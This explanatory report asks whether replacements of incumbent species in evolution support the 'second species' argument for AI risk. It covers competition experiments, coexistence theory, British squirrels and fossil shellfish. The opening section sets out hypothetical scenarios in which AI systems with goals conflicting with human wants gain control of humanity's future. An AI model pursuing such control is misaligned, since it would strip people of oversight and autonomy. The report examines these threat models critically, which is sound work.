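# Evolutionary replacements beyond humans as evidence about the fate of incumbents

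## The argument from human dominance and the question of other cases

An evolutionary replacement occurs when one species or group of species comes to occupy a place or way of life that another held before. Mammals, for instance, replaced dinosaurs as the large land animals. The established species is called the incumbent, and the one that arrives, newly evolves or spreads is the newcomer. Biologists study these replacements, and a common argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) uses one of them, the rise of humans over other animals, as a precedent.

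Klotz (2026) estimates in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that perhaps a few hundred thousand humans were alive 70,000 years ago; there are now more than eight billion. The usual explanation for this rise is general intelligence, the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across many domains. If that explanation is right, machines with more general intelligence than people might do to people what people did to other species. The rest of this report examines whether other replacements in the history of life support this inference, weaken it or have little to do with it.

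### The second species argument

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, give the argument in four steps. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior abilities to think and coordinate. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to humans', it will dominate humans in the same way. AI will in effect be such a species. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

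*Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a version from Grace's research group, AI Impacts, separates two claims that the opening step combines. The first is that when people and other animals want the same land, people tend to get it. The second is that people get it because they are cognitively more capable. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, but AI Impacts lists a counterargument to the second, which is that humans may dominate because they store information in culture and artefacts and pass it on, with individual brainpower mattering less. If so, a newcomer would need something like a culture to dominate in the same way. This may help humans less than it seems to, since software can copy what it has learned more easily than a person can teach it.

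The most important step for a study of replacements is the move from humans to "another species", which turns the history of one species into a general rule about newcomers.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke of a "gorilla problem" in the talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017) and set it out more fully in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). In Russell's account, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans around ten million years ago, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

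Russell presents the comparison with gorillas as a reason for unease, but he explains the danger differently. In the talk, he next asks why better AI might be a catastrophe, and answers that machines might pursue objectives people have specified badly. An interviewer, Danny Fortson of The Times of London, later objected that such superior machines would hardly go on working for the gorillas, meaning humans. Russell declined to assume that machines will treat humans as humans have treated other species.

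The name "second species" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, starts from how human control works: intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. AIs will eventually do better at the very tasks by which people keep control, and if those AIs do not want to obey, humanity could end up as the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo finds this too vague as it stands, and so defends a more exact version. Without a concerted effort at prevention, he holds, there is a significant chance that:

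1. people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans;
2. those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals;
3. their goals will conflict with what humans want;
4. their development will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo closes by saying he is most confident that people will build such AIs and least confident that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. Biology can provide evidence about the claim about control, but almost none about what an AI will want. This gap matters because Ngo also argues that humans needed a relentless drive to survive and thrive, as well as intelligence, to succeed. Every living newcomer has such a drive, or behaves as if it does, because lineages without one do not last, but a highly capable AI could lack it.

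The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument at the start of his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (Carlsmith, 2024). His premise is that artificial general intelligences would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and his conclusion is "That's scary." He immediately adds that this is "very far from airtight logic", but he likes it as an intuition pump, an image that makes a conclusion feel plausible without proving it. He also sees a weakness in the related comparison with arriving aliens, because people get to build the artificial intelligences. The ancestors of gorillas had no say in what humans would be like.

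Whether or not the argument is airtight, some people believe that AI will make humans obsolete and become the successor species. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of claims, attributes this view to six speakers. Only one speaker derives AI dominance from competitive selection, so speakers seem to use evolutionary vocabulary more often than evolutionary reasoning.

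### A class with one member

A car insurer knows little about a new customer, so it prices the policy using what it knows about similar drivers. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 drivers of the same age, with the same kind of car, had an accident last year. Those 1,000 drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one. The base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs within the class, is 5%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts the insurer with forecasters of extinction by AI, who, it argues, have no such reference class.

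The second species argument offers a class of cases with only one member, humans, who appeared with far more general intelligence than the animals around them and came to dominate them. Humans met many incumbents, including the many large mammals that vanished as people spread across the continents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds the Neanderthals in a passage that AI Impacts quotes. But because the newcomer is the same each time, we can learn a lot about humans from these encounters and hardly anything about newcomers in general.

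One success in one case is consistent with almost any underlying rate. Even if only one in ten newcomers of this kind came to dominate, the first on record would still have done so one time in ten. The case also wasn't drawn at random, because an intelligent lineage that failed early would have left no one behind to discuss it. Klotz raises a related worry that humans, who are themselves generally intelligent, judge the success of general intelligence by technology and control of the environment, which are the things general intelligence is good at.

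The choice of reference class matters as much as its size. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt defends reference classes against the complaint that the present is too unlike the past, because they help show what is actually new. His own example suggests that a forecaster who classes AI as a technology will worry much less than one who classes it with invasive species. No technology so far has caused a catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity within a decade, so being a technology is no great cause for alarm. But AI can also copy itself and adapt quickly, properties it shares with epidemics and invasive species, which do have a record of catastrophe.

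Steinhardt then asks whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones to extinction, and leaves the question open. The closest evidence he found was a 2022 report by Dembitzer and colleagues that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out in the wave of mammal extinctions at the end of the last ice age. This is mildly encouraging for an intelligent incumbent, though all those mammals faced a newcomer far more intelligent than themselves. But the finding concerns whether intelligence helps a species survive, and as Steinhardt notes, the argument needs evidence on whether intelligent species are more likely to eliminate others.

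Others doubt that there are many nonhuman cases. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that species have sometimes caused the extinction of less intelligent ones. But they say that people mostly cite extinctions caused by humans, and they are "unaware of any nonhuman example". They offer an opposite case from the Late Devonian, some 370 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. On a common view, this helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. More generally, they write, one species extinguishes another by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consuming, or by altering the climate or habitat. They see none of these at work with current AI, because people supply its energy, materials and hardware.

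Richards and colleagues, four researchers in AI, neuroscience and mathematics, know of no example, but this is fairly weak evidence that none exists because they do not describe a search. Their plant example also weakens their case. If plants could do that much damage, a newcomer does not need intelligence to ruin incumbents. Whether intelligence is enough remains open, so the example offers little comfort to people worried about AI. Richards and colleagues do establish that "more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones" is not a known law of biology, and that anyone who relies on it needs to supply cases.

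### What would count as a further case

Read strictly, Steinhardt's question may never have a larger sample, because no other species has anything like human general intelligence. Finding more cases requires widening the class from newcomers with more intelligence to newcomers with some new capability. Those cases resemble the human one less, and a new way of feeding or a new chemistry may be a poor stand-in for the ability to plan.

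With the class widened in this way, an event must meet four conditions to be usable. An incumbent must already be settled in the place or way of life at issue. A newcomer must be able to do something the incumbent cannot do, or does much less well. Researchers must know the outcome, which excludes many biological invasions still under way. A strict judge might exclude humans too, because *Homo sapiens* is only roughly 300,000 years old, compared with more than 450 million years for the horseshoe crabs that Klotz cites. Finally, there must be evidence about the cause, because incumbents also vanish for unrelated reasons, and a newcomer may then occupy a place that was already empty.

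Takeovers become famous because the newcomer won, while newcomers that failed leave few traces and attract few books. A collection of famous takeovers will therefore show newcomers winning nearly every time. The reference class should include failed arrivals on the same terms as the rest.

"Replacement" is also too coarse a word for what happens to incumbents. Five outcomes are worth keeping apart:

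- Extinction: the last member dies.
- Shrinkage: the incumbent survives with fewer individuals, less territory or, in the case of a group, fewer species.
- Loss of dominance: the incumbent may keep its numbers, but it no longer takes the largest share of the resources or sets the conditions under which others live.
- Coexistence: both parties persist, and the incumbent stays roughly where it was.
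- Absorption: the two join, through interbreeding or because one comes to live inside the other, and part of each carries on in the result.

The outcomes can overlap. Gorillas have declined in number and lost control of their surroundings, though they are not extinct. Absorption also has advocates in the debate about AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom AI Impacts also quotes, thought a merger of humans and machines was probably the best case.

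The gorilla problem is about control more than extinction. Russell defines it by supremacy and autonomy, and Ngo fears that humanity will be in second place and no longer able to create a worthwhile future. Neither requires extinction. Grace and Young record the objection that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. This objection has some force against a prediction of extinction but much less against the gorilla problem, since colonised peoples did lose control, often for generations. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates extinction from loss of control when quantifying the analogy, with one estimate for species lost and another for the share of resources that a newly superintelligent species controls.

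The distinction is hard to apply to fossils. They can show whether a lineage survived and, less reliably, how many species it had and where they lived. They show almost nothing about control, which is hard even to define for organisms that make no plans. Counting survivors will therefore make the incumbents' record look better than it was, because a lineage can survive for millions of years in the gorilla's position.

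### Biological terms and dates

For most animals, a species is a set of populations whose members can breed with one another. For bacteria and fossils, researchers use genetic or anatomical similarity instead, and they can usually trace extinctions in the fossil record only to the genus, a group of closely related species. A clade, or lineage, is an ancestor and all its descendants. Whether an incumbent counts as extinct can depend on which of these groups is meant. Birds descend from dinosaurs, so the dinosaur clade survives, although all its other branches are extinct.

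A species' niche is the set of conditions it tolerates, resources it uses and enemies it has to cope with. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common when their bearers leave more surviving offspring. This process can adapt a population only to dangers it has already met.

Species die out steadily even without a catastrophe, a process biologists call background extinction. Steinhardt puts the rate at about one extinction per species per million years, though estimates for a single group differ by a factor of four or more. At that rate, a hundred species would lose about four of their number in 40,000 years. In a mass extinction, a large share of the world's species disappears within a geologically short time. Averaged over million-year intervals, the extinction rate during pulses in the fossil record is roughly two to ten times the background rate. Averaging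 over so long a period understates how severe a sudden event, such as an asteroid strike, was while it lasted.

Klotz dates the first life to between 3.7 and 4.0 billion years ago and the rapid diversification of animal body plans to about 540 million years ago. The main events that could add to the sample are spread across most of that span, and the origin of mitochondria has the least certain date.

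| Event | Approximate date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Great Oxidation Event | 2.4 billion years ago | Oxygen from photosynthetic bacteria built up in the air |
| Origin of mitochondria | 2 to 1.5 billion years ago | A bacterium became a permanent part of another cell |
| End-Cretaceous mass extinction | 66 million years ago | All dinosaurs except birds died out, and mammals diversified |
| Great American Biotic Interchange | Mostly the last 3 million years | Mammals crossed between North and South America |
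| Spread of humans across the continents | 50,000 to 10,000 years ago | Many large mammals died out |
| Species introductions by people | Mostly the last 500 years, much earlier on some islands | Animals, plants and microbes reached places they could not have reached alone |

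## When competing species coexist and when one excludes the other

A newcomer that does better than an incumbent does not always remove it, because the outcome also depends on how much their needs overlap. Ecologists have worked this out most fully for pairs of competing species, first in laboratory tubes and then with equations.

### Gause's experiments and Hardin's principle

The classic experiments used *Paramecium*, a group of single-celled freshwater organisms that eat bacteria. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Moscow biologist Georgy Gause describes growing *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* in small tubes of salt solution, separately and together. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge and replaced the old liquid with fresh liquid containing a fixed dose of bacteria. The food supply therefore stayed level, and neither species could move elsewhere.

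Grown separately on the smaller of two food doses, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, with a potential growth rate of 1.12 a day against 0.79. In the mixed tubes, both species grew for about five days, until together they were eating all the food. *P. aurelia* then kept growing while *P. caudatum* dwindled and finally disappeared.

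Gause reports in his 1936 review, *The Principles of Biocoenology*, that another pair, *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria*, formed a stable mixture. *P. aurelia* fed mostly on bacteria floating in the upper liquid and *P. bursaria* mostly on yeast that had sunk to the bottom, although both could live anywhere in the tube. A more recent experiment, *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, found another difference between *P. bursaria* and its competitors, which is that it carries green algae inside its cells that supply it with food. *P. bursaria* coexisted with other bacteria-eaters when it had its algae, but one species excluded the other when it didn't.

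The American biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) gave the idea behind these results its best-known wording in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*: "Complete competitors cannot coexist". If two populations that do not interbreed live in the same territory and occupy exactly the same niche, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other will eventually die out. Hardin adds that no two things in the real world are exactly equal, so one population will always multiply faster.

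To show why a tiny difference is enough, Hardin imagines a bank that pays one depositor 2% interest and another 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to their holdings. Eventually the depositor with the better rate has everything. Starting from equal shares, that depositor would need about 47,000 years to reach 99% of the money. Hardin would call that quick, since he has geological time in mind, but an ecologist who watched two species with such a small difference for ten years would see them coexisting.

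### When a newcomer can invade

The equations that ecologists use for this problem come from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on them in the 1920s and early 1930s. Let species 1 be the incumbent and species 2 the newcomer:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂]

The symbols have these meanings:

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN/dt is how fast each is changing at time t.
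- r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each species multiplies when it is rare and has no competitor.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the sizes at which each population levels off on its own.
- α₁₂ is the harm that one newcomer does to the incumbent's growth, compared with the harm done by one extra incumbent. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two newcomers cost the incumbents as much as one more of their own kind. α₂₁ is the same thing in the other direction.

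Suppose a few newcomers arrive where the incumbents live alone at their carrying capacity, so N₁ equals K₁. N₂ is small enough to leave out of the brackets, and the newcomers' growth rate per individual becomes r₂(1 − α₂₁K₁/K₂). If α₂₁K₁ is less than K₂, this rate is positive and the newcomers increase. Otherwise they die out.

Whether the incumbents survive depends on the same calculation with the roles reversed. Suppose the newcomers have grown to K₂ and only a few incumbents are left. Those few can recover if α₁₂K₂ is less than K₁. Together, the two tests give four possible outcomes.

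| Can newcomers increase when rare? | Can incumbents increase when rare? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| Yes | No | The newcomer excludes the incumbent |
| No | Yes | The newcomer fails |
| No | No | Whichever species is common at the start wins |

The outcome in the bottom row occurs when each species harms the other more than it harms itself. A newcomer may then fail against an incumbent that it would have beaten if both had started in equal numbers.

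The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in either test, so the predicted outcome depends only on the carrying capacities and competition coefficients. Gause calculated the coefficients from food consumption. One unit of *P. caudatum* ate as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, and one unit of *P. aurelia* ate as much as 0.61 units of *P. caudatum*. Multiplying 1.64 by 64, the carrying capacity of *P. caudatum*, gives about 105, which is the carrying capacity of *P. aurelia*. With these numbers, neither species increases or declines when rare, so the equations do not predict a winner.

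Gause attributed the result to his own sampling. Each day he removed about a tenth of the population to count it and then destroyed the sample, and *P. aurelia* replaced its losses faster. Adding a daily loss of a tenth to the equations lowers the two carrying capacities to about 96 and 56. *P. aurelia* can then increase when rare, because 1.64 × 56 is about 92, which is below 96, while *P. caudatum* can't. So faster breeding can determine which species wins if something keeps removing individuals of both.

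### Overlap and advantage

The ecologist Peter Chesson rewrote these conditions in terms of niche overlap and the fitness ratio. Niche overlap, ρ, is the degree to which the same resources, enemies and conditions limit both species. The fitness ratio compares how well the two compete on average. According to *Methods for calculating coexistence mechanisms* (2022), two species coexist if the fitness ratio lies between ρ and 1/ρ.

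This is the pair of tests above in a new form. Write f for the newcomer's fitness divided by the incumbent's. In the Lotka-Volterra equations,

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁) and f = (K₂/K₁) × √(α₁₂/α₂₁).

Dividing ρ by f gives α₂₁K₁/K₂, which must be below 1 for the newcomer to invade. Multiplying ρ by f gives α₁₂K₂/K₁, which must be below 1 for the incumbent to recover. The newcomer can therefore invade when f is greater than ρ, and the incumbent survives when f is less than 1/ρ.

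A newcomer that is 1.5 times as fit as the incumbent excludes the incumbent if their overlap is 0.8, because coexistence then requires a fitness ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. If the overlap is 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 2 and both persist. At this fitness ratio, both persist only if the overlap is below two-thirds. The table assumes that the incumbent alone would number 100 and the newcomer alone 150, and that each harms the other equally.

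| Niche overlap ρ | Fitness ratios that allow coexistence | Incumbents left | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 5 | 73 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 33 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.67 | 16 | 141 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0 | 150 |

The newcomer has the same advantage in every row, yet the incumbent's fate ranges from a modest decline to extinction. At an overlap of 0.95, a newcomer with an advantage of only 6% eliminates the incumbent, while at 0.2 a newcomer four times as fit does not. Even a large advantage is therefore little help in predicting the incumbent's fate unless the overlap is also known. How closely two species resemble each other is a poor guide to their overlap, as the sabre-toothed predators of South America show.

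The incumbent can fare poorly even when both species persist. At an overlap of 0.5, it loses two-thirds of its numbers, and the newcomer makes up four out of five individuals. At the same overlap, a species only 0.6 times as fit as the incumbent can establish itself, so a successful arrival does not prove that the newcomer is superior.

*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) stresses that secure coexistence requires some stabilising mechanism, however small the difference in fitness between the species. A stabilising mechanism is anything that makes members of a species compete more with one another than with the other species. For *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria*, the mechanism was feeding in different parts of the tube.

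### How well measurements predict outcomes

To use the condition, ecologists grow species alone and together, fit a model to the results and calculate the two quantities. Buche, Spaak and colleagues collected such measurements for 953 pairs of species in *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups* (2022). The pairs were annual plants, perennial plants, phytoplankton (drifting algae), and bacteria or yeasts.

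They measured niche difference, the opposite of overlap, on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (none). Pairs predicted to coexist had a median niche difference of 0.864, compared with 0.019 for other pairs. Their median fitness differences were 0.362 and 0.411 respectively, which were not significantly different statistically. In this collection, then, predicted coexistence depended almost entirely on niche overlap rather than on one species' fitness advantage.

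Buche and colleagues calculated the outcomes from the same niche and fitness differences, because most of the experiments were too short to show which species would survive. The result is striking, but it is not a successful forecast. The sample also makes the result less informative about newcomers. Most of the pairs already lived in the same places, and species that compete on very unequal terms may not have lasted there long enough for anyone to study them. Buche and colleagues point out that studies of species without a shared history found a larger role for fitness differences.

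The collection contains no animals either. *More niche partitioning than necessary for coexistence* fills a small part of that gap. It used chemical traces of diet to estimate overlap among large plant-eating mammals and found more separation than they needed to offset their fitness differences, across body weights from about 40 to 600 kilograms. These species, too, have long lived alongside each other.

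Adler, Detto and colleagues (2026) are less confident about the whole method in the most recent review, *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?*, which examined 84 studies, 61 of them on niche and fitness differences. They credit this work with progress on how traits, relatedness and soil organisms affect coexistence. But they say researchers have rarely checked their models rigorously, and they recommend testing them against independent data.

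One concern is that there are many ways to measure niche and fitness differences; Buche and colleagues counted eleven. Armitage (2024) also re-examined predictions of how changing rainfall would alter coexistence among plants and found that they depended on the choice of model. When he accounted for measurement error throughout the calculations, most of the predicted changes had fairly weak support.

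Terry (2025), in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, ran a rare experimental test of whether the theory can predict when a species will die out. He kept fruit flies over many generations as the temperature rose, with and without a competitor that tolerated heat better. The predicted time when coexistence would end overlapped with the average observed time of extinction, but individual predictions were imprecise. Forecasts will probably be less accurate for a forest than for two kinds of fly in a laboratory.

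### What the equations leave out

The equations treat each α as a fixed number, but Gause knew that it changed over time in his own tubes. In the first days *P. caudatum* grew better with *P. aurelia* than without it, so the coefficient for the effect of *P. aurelia* on *P. caudatum* was negative, near −1. It rose to 0.61 as food ran short.

Which species is fitter also depends on conditions, and a change in conditions can reverse the advantage. *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth* (Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov, 1934) reports separate experiments in which *P. caudatum* multiplied faster and *P. aurelia* better resisted the waste that builds up in old liquid. *P. caudatum* therefore has the advantage when success depends on using food quickly, and *P. aurelia* when it depends on surviving waste.

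If the setting keeps changing, neither species may ever exclude the other. Dozens of species of phytoplankton share a lake although only a handful of nutrients limit them, a puzzle that the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson named the paradox of the plankton in 1961. Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, describe two solutions that rely on changes over time. In one, the storage effect, different species do well under different conditions. *Coexistence in the face of uncertainty* (2015) explains that if each competitor has periods in which it does better than the others, several may persist on one limiting resource.

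Johnson and Hastings also explain why the test of increasing when rare can mislead. Some species cannot grow from very low numbers, for example because individuals fail to find mates, but do well once they are common. Such a species fails the test but may still coexist with its competitors. A newcomer can also increase at first and later lose to the residents, which theorists call "the resident strikes back". Adler and colleagues think these problems qualify the theory but are not reasons to give it up.

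Evolution can also change niche and fitness differences. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* measured coexistence between strains of baker's yeast and a bacterium in an adaptation experiment. Fitness differences accounted for 48% of the variation in how strongly they coexisted, and niche differences for less than 9%. This is nearly the reverse of what Buche and colleagues found. The experiment used only one pair of microbes, but it suggests that their result may not hold while competitors are still adapting.

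Finally, a test tube has no refuges. Gause noted that in nature one competitor may win in one niche and the other in a neighboring niche, so both remain in the wider area.

### Red and grey squirrels in Britain

Landowners in Britain began releasing grey squirrels from North America in the 1870s. Greys have since replaced the native red squirrel across most of England and Wales. Reds survive mainly in Scotland, in parts of northern England and on some islands.

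Red and grey squirrels eat many of the same seeds and nuts. In broadleaved woodland, greys have a clear advantage because they digest acorns better and reach higher densities. They take food, including what reds have stored, so fewer young reds establish themselves. They seldom drive out adult reds by fighting. Large conifer forests suit greys less well, and reds have lasted longer there.

Greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely makes them ill but kills most of the reds that catch it, often within two weeks. Where greys carried the virus, reds declined roughly twenty times as fast as where they did not. Greys can replace reds without the virus, as they have in northern Italy, where researchers have found no squirrelpox. But the virus makes each grey far more harmful to the reds, even though the two species eat no more of the same food than before. In the equations this raises α₁₂,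 which increases both the overlap and the greys' advantage.

The pine marten, a predator about the size of a cat, has the opposite effect. People had killed off most of Britain's and Ireland's martens by the early twentieth century. As martens returned to parts of Ireland and Scotland, grey squirrels declined and reds came back. Martens eat both species but seem to reduce grey numbers more, perhaps because reds have lived alongside martens for thousands of years and are warier. This evidence comes mainly from comparing places with more and fewer martens, so other differences between those places may have contributed, though the same pattern in two countries makes coincidence less likely.

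A model that included only the two squirrel species would underestimate how quickly reds disappear where the virus is present, and it would not predict that they could recover. People have also changed the outcome directly by trapping out the greys on the island of Anglesey, after which the reds returned.

### Does the exclusion principle have empirical support?

Freitas-Groff remarks in a footnote to *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that the competitive exclusion principle appears not to have much empirical support. But laboratory experiments do support it, including Gause's tubes and the flour beetles that Thomas Park and his collaborators kept in closed containers for more than a decade. According to Hardin, one of the two beetle species died out in every experiment. The survivor varied even when the experimenters tried to hold conditions constant, so they could not predict which species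 would win.

The remark has more force outside the laboratory, for a reason Hardin himself gives. If two similar species meet and one vanishes, an ecologist can count this in favour of the principle. If both survive, the ecologist concludes that their niches must differ and looks for the difference. Hardin acknowledges that no observation could refute the principle. He compares it with Newton's first law, which nobody can test on its own because no object is free of outside forces. He argues that scientists test whole models, and that the principle is one part of a model.

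That is a reasonable defence of a piece of mathematics, but a statement that fits every outcome gains little support from any of them. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in *Science* later that year, saw little justification for believing the principle as usually formulated and warned that such a maxim could lead people to neglect important evidence. Simha and colleagues (2022) make the related complaint that the principle requires ecologists to find a hidden difference behind every case of coexistence.

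Chesson's condition is less open to this objection, because researchers can measure overlap and fitness first and then see which species survive. Terry's fruit fly experiment did this, but there have been too few such tests to say how reliable the condition is in the wild.

Freitas-Groff also suggests that newly capable species seldom seem to eliminate others, and that this is some evidence against the competitive exclusion principle. The evidence is weak because the principle applies only to complete competitors, and an incumbent survives even a much fitter newcomer if their overlap is low enough. Introduced competitors rarely cause extinctions, but we would see the same record if they overlapped only partly with incumbents. A case would count against the theory if the incumbent survived even though the measured overlap and the newcomer's measured advantage were large enough to predict its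 exclusion.

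## How fossils distinguish competitive from opportunistic replacement

Gause could watch *P. caudatum* disappear from his tubes, but palaeontologists study replacements millions of years later, mostly from lists of which species or genera lived where and when. They use these lists to try to distinguish competitive from opportunistic replacement. In a competitive replacement, a newcomer lineage expands and causes the incumbent to decline. In an opportunistic replacement, something else removes the incumbent, and the newcomer expands into the vacated space. Only a competitive replacement is evidence that a newcomer can displace an incumbent that would otherwise have done well.

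### The double wedge

Palaeontologists often draw the history of a lineage as a band whose width shows the number of genera or families alive at each time. If one band narrows while another widens, the two look like wedges pointing in opposite directions, so palaeontologists call the pattern a double wedge. Many once read it as proof of competition between the two lineages.

Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, treats the double wedge, in which one lineage declines as another expands, as a test that can rule out competition but not confirm it. If the incumbent was already declining before the newcomer arrived, the newcomer did not start the decline, and the competitive explanation fails. Even when the double wedge does appear, a cooling climate could have harmed one lineage and helped the other, or the two could have lived on different continents and never met.

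A slow double wedge is also an odd result for direct competition. Even Hardin's nearly equal depositors took only about 47,000 years to produce a winner, while the time intervals in many fossil studies last several million years, so one species excluding another would look like a sudden swap. A wedge that takes 50 million years to form requires a weaker effect spread over many species, in which the newcomers make the incumbent group's species die out slightly more often or split into new species slightly less often.

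Jablonski describes two other patterns that competition can leave in the fossil record. In interference, two lineages slow each other's growth and both survive. In incumbency, the established lineage holds the newcomer back until something else removes the incumbent. An opportunistic replacement can therefore follow plenty of competition that the incumbent was winning.

### Four tests

A competitive explanation has to pass at least four tests:

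1. **The two lineages overlapped in time and place.** A species cannot compete with another that it never met.
2. **They had similar ecology.** *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids*, a study of extinct dogs, warns that overlapping diversity curves are not enough to infer competition. Researchers also need similar body forms, as a stand-in for similar use of resources.
3. **The decline began after the newcomer arrived or started to expand.**
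4. **No outside shock explains both changes.** A mass extinction or a shift in climate can cut down one lineage and make room for the other.

Gaps in the fossil record make the timing of a replacement uncertain. A lineage almost always originated before its oldest known fossil and died out after its youngest. Two lineages that met may therefore seem never to have coexisted, and a newcomer with few early fossils may seem to have arrived after a decline it helped cause.

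### How many replacements could be competitive?

The palaeontologist Michael Benton reviewed the subject in *Progress and competition in macroevolution* (1987) and then tried to count the cases. Benton and Storrs complain in *Replacement events among tetrapods* that expectations of progress had influenced explanations of large replacements. They plotted the time range of every family of tetrapods (the group that contains amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals) since the Devonian and sorted the families by habitat, diet and region. A new family counted as a possible competitive replacement only if it overlapped in time with a potential competitor or followed closely after it.

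Only about 5% of cases met this minimum. Most families seem to have arisen in combinations of habitat and diet that no potential competitor occupied at the time. Benton extended the work in two 1996 papers, including *On the nonprevalence of competitive replacement in the evolution of tetrapods*. Their data cover 840 families and are listed in the University of Bristol's *Fossil tetrapod families*.

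The 5% figure counts candidates for competitive replacement, so the true share could be much smaller. The figure could also be too low, because it depends on how finely the families are sorted. The 1996 scheme has three body sizes, twelve diets and six habitats, which makes 216 combinations before region is included. Two families that ate much of the same food could easily fall into different combinations and be missed. A survey of families also cannot detect a species that displaced another within its own family.

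Benton and Storrs divided by all new families, most of which had no obvious incumbent to face, so their figure does not measure the chance that a newcomer defeats an incumbent. The share of replaced incumbents that lost to a competitor could be much higher than that figure.

### Clams and brachiopods

The best-known dispute concerns two groups of shellfish, brachiopods and bivalves (clams, mussels, oysters and their relatives). Brachiopods have two shells and filter food from seawater, as most clams do, but the two groups are only distantly related. Brachiopods were among the most common animals on the sea floor before the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago. Bivalves now greatly outnumber them.

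The case for competition begins with physiology. Steele-Petrovic, in *The physiological differences between articulate brachiopods and filter-feeding bivalves*, argues that the two groups overlapped greatly in their needs for food and space. Bivalves also have considerably more energy for producing offspring, relative to their weight. In the previous section's terms, this would mean high overlap and a fitter newcomer.

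Gould and Calloway (1980), in *Clams and brachiopods*, challenged the other half of the case for competitive replacement, the double wedge. Louis Agassiz had used it in the nineteenth century to argue that clams were generally superior, and textbooks still presented it as the standard example. Gould and Calloway found that clams had not gradually replaced brachiopods, and called the two groups "ships that pass in the night". A single event, the Permian extinction, caused the switch by hitting brachiopods very hard and clams relatively little.

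The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski answered with a model borrowed from population ecology. It resembles the Lotka-Volterra equations, but counts genera where those count individuals. In a simple form, for brachiopods (1) and bivalves (2),

dD₁/dt = r₁D₁ × [1 − (D₁ + D₂) / K₁]

where D is the number of genera, and r₁ and K₁ are again the growth rate and the carrying capacity. A matching equation describes the bivalves. Suppose K₁ is 400. Brachiopods then start to shrink once the two groups together pass 400 genera, even if only 250 of those are brachiopods. If the bivalves have a higher limit, they keep growing and push the brachiopods down.

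In this scheme, a mass extinction is a sudden drop in both numbers, which then follow the equations again. Jablonski reports that in Sepkoski's model the Permian extinction sped up the rise of the modern marine fauna, which would have happened anyway. Gould and Calloway could therefore be right about the timing of the switch but wrong about its underlying cause.

According to Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, the model predicts that brachiopods were declining well before the Permian extinction and that growth in bivalve diversity slowed towards the present. Their estimates show neither pattern. Brachiopods were highly diverse in the Permian, and bivalves have gained genera rapidly over the last 66 million years.

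Lee Hsiang Liow, Trond Reitan and Paul Harnik reopened the question in 2015 with a different method. They first estimated how often genera of each group arose and died out, allowing for genera that had left no fossils in a given interval. They then asked whether changes in one rate came before changes in another and helped to predict them. Economists call such a relationship Granger causality. The core of the method is an equation in which a rate X₂ wanders at random around a long-run average, m₂, and keeps returning towards it:

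dX₂ = −a₂ × [X₂ − m₂ − β(X₁ − m₁)] dt + random change

The constant a₂ sets how strongly X₂ returns to its average. The other rate, X₁, has no effect on X₂ if β is zero, but if β is positive, a rise in X₁ above its average later raises X₂.

Liow, Reitan and Harnik found such a link from bivalve extinction to brachiopod origination, with brachiopods producing more new genera after bivalves had lost some. They concluded that the two groups were "more than ships that pass in the night". If they were right, bivalves limited the formation of new brachiopod genera, but this does not show that bivalves drove existing brachiopods extinct.

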